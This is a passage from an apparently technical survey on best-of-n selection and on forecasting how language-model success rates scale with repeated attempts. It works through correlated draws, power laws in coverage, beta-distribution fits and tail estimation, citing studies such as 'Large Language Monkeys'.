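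Another approach is to discount less reliable scores more heavily. Suppose true quality is standard normal, and one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 1 while another scores 4 with an error variance of 4. By the formula for k, their expected qualities are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that such pessimistic selection, if set up correctly, can strictly beat best-of-n in a model with normally distributed quality. The gain depends on knowing which scores are less reliable, because discounting equally noisy scores leaves their order unchanged.

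*Best-of-Tails* (2026) selects more like best-of-n when the proxy scores have a light tail and more pessimistically when the tail is heavy. This requires no labelled answers, but the overall tail doesn't show whether the highest scores belong to good answers or bad ones. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if it comes from correct answers.

*Whether or Where?* found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where a cap would help, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The true quality of the top-scoring answers was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.98. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.97, so a standard test of the reward model would have identified nearly the same problem cases.

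A setting that works for one generator may fail for another. On the programming task, the eighth of answers that Eurus-7B scored highest was 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

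## Forecasting the curve for a real generator (from 2024)

The curves in earlier sections assume a known score distribution and independent draws. Someone with a real generator has only a modest sample of its output and must use it to forecast what a search ten or a hundred times larger would find. Since 2024, several groups have tested such forecasts on language models. The forecasts fail most often because draws have something in common, repeat each other, or come from problems that vary widely in difficulty.

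### Draws that share a component

Suppose all the applicants for a job studied under the same professor, whose teaching raises or lowers all their scores together. Each score is then the sum of a shared part C and a separate part E_i:

X_i = √ρ·C + √(1−ρ)·E_i

If C and the E_i are independent standard normal variables, every score has a standard deviation of 1 and any two scores have correlation ρ. The shared part adds the same amount to every candidate, so it can't affect who wins, and it averages zero over many searches. The winner is the candidate with the highest E_i, so the expected gain is

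√(1−ρ)·a_n

With a correlation of 0.5 between candidates, the best of 100 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the 2.51 expected if they were independent. This is about as good as the best of 16 independent candidates. The best of 1,000 correlated candidates is about as good as the best of 56 independent ones.

A language model's fresh answers to a single prompt are independent, but the formula still matters when a forecaster pools answers to many prompts. Suppose the pooled scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the variance comes from differences in prompt difficulty. Choosing among answers to one prompt doesn't benefit from those differences, so the best of 100 gains 17.7 points on average, not the 25.1 that the pooled standard deviation implies.

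### Generators that repeat themselves

Drawing the same answer again can't improve the result. If a generator has m equally likely outputs, n draws produce on average m·(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n) different ones. With 100 possible outputs, 100 draws find about 63 of them and 1,000 draws find practically all. If the scores of the 100 outputs are like normal draws, the search levels off at an average of 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the average best of 1,000 stays below the 3.24 that the normal formula predicts. When some outputs are much more common than others, the curve flattens more gradually, because n draws mostly find outputs with a probability above about 1/n.

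### Why averages over many problems follow a power law

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one of n attempts solves. If a checker recognises every correct answer, coverage is the success rate of best-of-n. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the tiny model Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

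These gains are large, but would be far larger if all problems were equally hard. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, the chance of all 250 attempts failing would be 0.841^250, or about 2 × 10^(−19). Yet 44% of the bugs were still unfixed after 250 attempts. The success chance p varies so much between problems that the easy ones account for most of the single-attempt average, and the problems left for later attempts have a much smaller p.

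Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power of n for most models and tasks, though the fit was visibly worse for one model writing formal proofs. This is puzzling because the failure rate on a single problem, (1−p)^n, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and explained how the average across problems can still follow a power law.

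1. For small p, the failure rate (1−p)^n is close to e^(−pn). After n attempts, problems with p well above 1/n are almost certainly solved, and those with p well below 1/n are almost certainly not.
2. Suppose the density of p across problems is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero. The average failure rate is then about the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pn), which is C·Γ(b)·n^(−b).

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, then b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(n+1). A smaller b means more problems that are nearly impossible. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts when b is 0.5, and about ten times as many when b is 0.3.

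Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this pile-up of small p. This explains an exception in earlier data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. The failure rate of attacks on the model Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded at least once within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the fall in the average. A finite set of problems also can't follow a power law forever. Once n is well above 1/p for the hardest solvable problem, only the impossible ones remain unsolved and the curve goes flat.

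The theory may also explain why coverage curves for models in the same family have similar shapes, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, as Brown and colleagues found. For hard problems the failure rate depends only on the product pn, so a model that is ten times as likely to solve each hard problem reaches the same coverage with a tenth of the attempts.

All this assumes a perfect checker. On MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When majority voting or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

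### Forecasts from a few attempts per problem

The weighting method from an earlier section gives the curve only up to the number of attempts already made on each problem. The simplest way to go further is to fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that such lines often predict success rates above 100%.

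A line that looks sensible can still give a wrong forecast if the early attempts mostly reflect the easier problems. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after n attempts is 0.9/n + 0.1/n^0.2. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.4% will remain unsolved at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term starts small but later dominates.

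Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success chances and computed the curve from that. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method underestimated success at large n, and traced the problem to its grouping of success chances into bins. They fitted a beta distribution, which covers the range 0 to 1, directly to the counts of successes, and made more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes. In one simulation, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from a total of 256 attempts on 64 problems. The typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the earlier method. The simulated success chances followed a beta distribution, so this tested the fitting procedure but not the assumption that real success chances do too. On real mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, their forecasts were also the most accurate of the three methods.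 They caution that they could check forecasts only up to 10,000 attempts per problem, while AI companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that.

No fitting procedure can determine the curve from one attempt per problem alone. Suppose a researcher makes one attempt at each of a million problems and half succeed. Every problem may have p = 0.5, or half may be trivial and half impossible. The data fit both cases equally well, but a second attempt at each problem would raise the share of problems solved to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

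*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves the general version. With n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Success rates for more than n attempts also depend on the averages of higher powers. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but generally can't determine the higher ones.

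To see how much this matters, they used the records Brown and colleagues released, which have 10,000 attempts per problem. The table shows all the failure rates at 1,000 attempts that are still possible when the results at 16 or 64 attempts are known exactly. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CodeContests a set of programming problems.

| Problems and model | Actual failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
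|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

From 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate for the larger model on MATH is about 2,600 times the lowest. From 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow, but they exclude sampling error, which is considerable with only about 130 problems.

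On GSM8K, a beta distribution fitted to the results at 64 attempts still predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, about 200 times lower than the actual 0.21%. One of the 127 problems accounts for that whole 0.21%. Its success chance was 0.13%, while the other 126 had chances above 20%. It stays unsolved after 1,000 attempts 27% of the time, which averages to 0.21% over the 127 problems. A smooth curve fitted to the other 126 doesn't account for it. In the other three cases, the forecast failure rate was 6% to 43% too high.

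On CodeContests, the model failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 of the 140 problems. It may be unable to solve them, or it may have a chance of up to about 3 in 10,000 on each attempt. Even at that rate, it would fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the data whether coverage is near its ceiling or will keep rising for another million attempts.

Forecasts can work well when the sample includes enough hard cases. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) applies similar mathematics to image search, where the correct image ranks lower as more images outscore it. If a random image outscores it with probability p, the correct image stays ahead of N others with probability (1−p)^N. From 5 million images, the method predicted an average precision of 0.26 for a collection of 100 million, and the measured value was 0.27. A model that gave every query the same p predicted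 zero, although for 55% of the queries nothing in the full collection outscored the correct image.

### Fitting the upper tail

When scores are continuous, the forecaster needs the upper tail of the score distribution. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the tail is normal above some threshold and that the rest can have any shape. They checked this on reward-model scores for a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. In two samples of 5,000 answers, a normal curve fitted to the top fifth followed the tail closely, even though the full distribution was skewed. Their forecast has three steps:

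1. Draw a pilot sample and keep the top tenth of the scores.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of that top tenth. In a normal distribution these are μ + 1.755σ and 0.411σ, which gives μ and σ.
3. Forecast the best of N as μ + σ·a_N.

For N = 1,000, the forecast is the mean of the top tenth plus 3.6 times its standard deviation, so any error in that standard deviation is multiplied by 3.6. The experiments used pilot samples of 20 answers for a budget of 100 and 65 for a budget of 1,000, so the top tenth contained between two and seven answers.

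Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / m) for a pilot sample of m answers, up to an unspecified constant. If the scores are normal, a standard approximation puts the forecast's error at about 0.7σ for 65 pilot answers. Going from 65 draws to 1,000 adds only 0.9σ to the best score, so the error is nearly as large as the forecast improvement. Fitting a normal curve to all 65 answers would cut the error to about 0.3σ, but the forecast would be wrong whenever the bulk of the distribution isn't normal. *Best-of-Tails* describes the same trade-off in its tail estimates, where using fewer top scores reduces bias but increases random error.

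A more flexible method also estimates the type of tail from the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can produce false positives, and choosing the wrong tail can make forecasts badly wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecast how often a deployed model would receive queries very likely to trigger an unwanted answer, using 100 to 1,000 test queries that included few or none of that kind. Forecasts that assumed a Gumbel-type tail worked well. A log-normal fit underestimated the extreme values only moderately, but as a result it greatly underestimated how often they occur.

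### Spending draws where the tail is promising

Li and colleagues use their forecasts to guide a search. The program writes several 100-token openings, completes each one m times and forecasts the best result from each. It then spends the rest of the budget on the most promising opening. Completions of the same opening share a component, as in the correlation formula, and this method selects on both the shared part and the separate parts.

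Suppose the quality of an opening and the contribution of its completion are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. An ordinary best-of-1,000 search then gains √2 × 3.24 = 4.58. Completing 71 openings seven times each, then completing the one with the best average about 500 more times, gains about 5.3. An ordinary search would need about 6,000 draws to match that. The experiments used eight openings and 65 completions each for a budget of 1,000, which gains only about 4.5 in this example. That split beats the ordinary search if completions vary twice as much as openings, which is plausible when the opening is only 100 tokens long.

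The guided search achieved higher reward than ordinary best-of-n at every budget. On 30 competition problems with 1,000 answers each, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a total reward of 120.2 with the guided search and 92.9 with the ordinary one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1. The size of these gains is uncertain, because the paper also gives 337.9 as the ordinary search's total for the same larger model, problems and budget. At a budget of 500, choosing openings by their forecast best result gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing them by their average. The forecasts can be useful despite their large errors, because the program only has to rank the openings. However, a higher total need not mean more correct answers, because the totals are proxy scores.

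### Choosing a generator for a fixed budget

If each draw costs c, a budget of B buys B/c draws, and for normal scores the expected best is

μ + σ·a_(B/c)

Brown and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. Five attempts per bug with the cheaper DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug fixed 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found that, for the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

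Wang and colleagues use the formula to explain when it is worth using a generator whose draws each take more of the budget. If each draw takes c times as much of the budget B, and both generators have standard deviation σ, its mean must be higher by about σ·ln c/√(2 ln B). This gap shrinks as the budget grows, as an earlier section showed for c = 10. A more varied generator can also win without a higher mean. If each of its draws takes ten times as much of the budget and its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large, it overtakes the other generator once the budget would cover about 180 of the other's draws.

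This explains their results for teams of AI agents. A team of 100 agents uses the whole budget on one draw, so it gains nothing from selection, because a_1 is zero. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried such large teams. A single team's average score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, although each size had at most a handful of runs.

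The formula also predicts that teams gain more than lone agents from a larger budget, because teams are still on the steep part of the curve. Doubling the budget from 10 agents to 20 gives teams of ten two draws instead of one, which adds 0.56σ, and gives lone agents 20 draws instead of 10, which adds 0.33σ. If both have the same spread, teams should gain 1.7 times as much. The measured ratio, averaged over 12 tasks, was about 2.

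At equal dollar cost, teams built on a 27-billion-parameter model beat the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6-sol scored well, but its scores varied little from run to run, so running it repeatedly added little.

The normal formula is less reliable for the actual scores. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it predicted a best-of-100 score for lone agents that was higher than any agent achieved. On a task about writing fast code for a graphics chip, lone agents averaged 7.3 with a standard deviation of 3.3, which gives a forecast of 15.5. But their scores clustered just below 12, and the measured best of 100 was 11.8. Teams reached 16.5, an advantage of 40% where the formula had predicted 1%. The team figures are uncertain because each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the estimated best of ten depends almost entirely on the top run.
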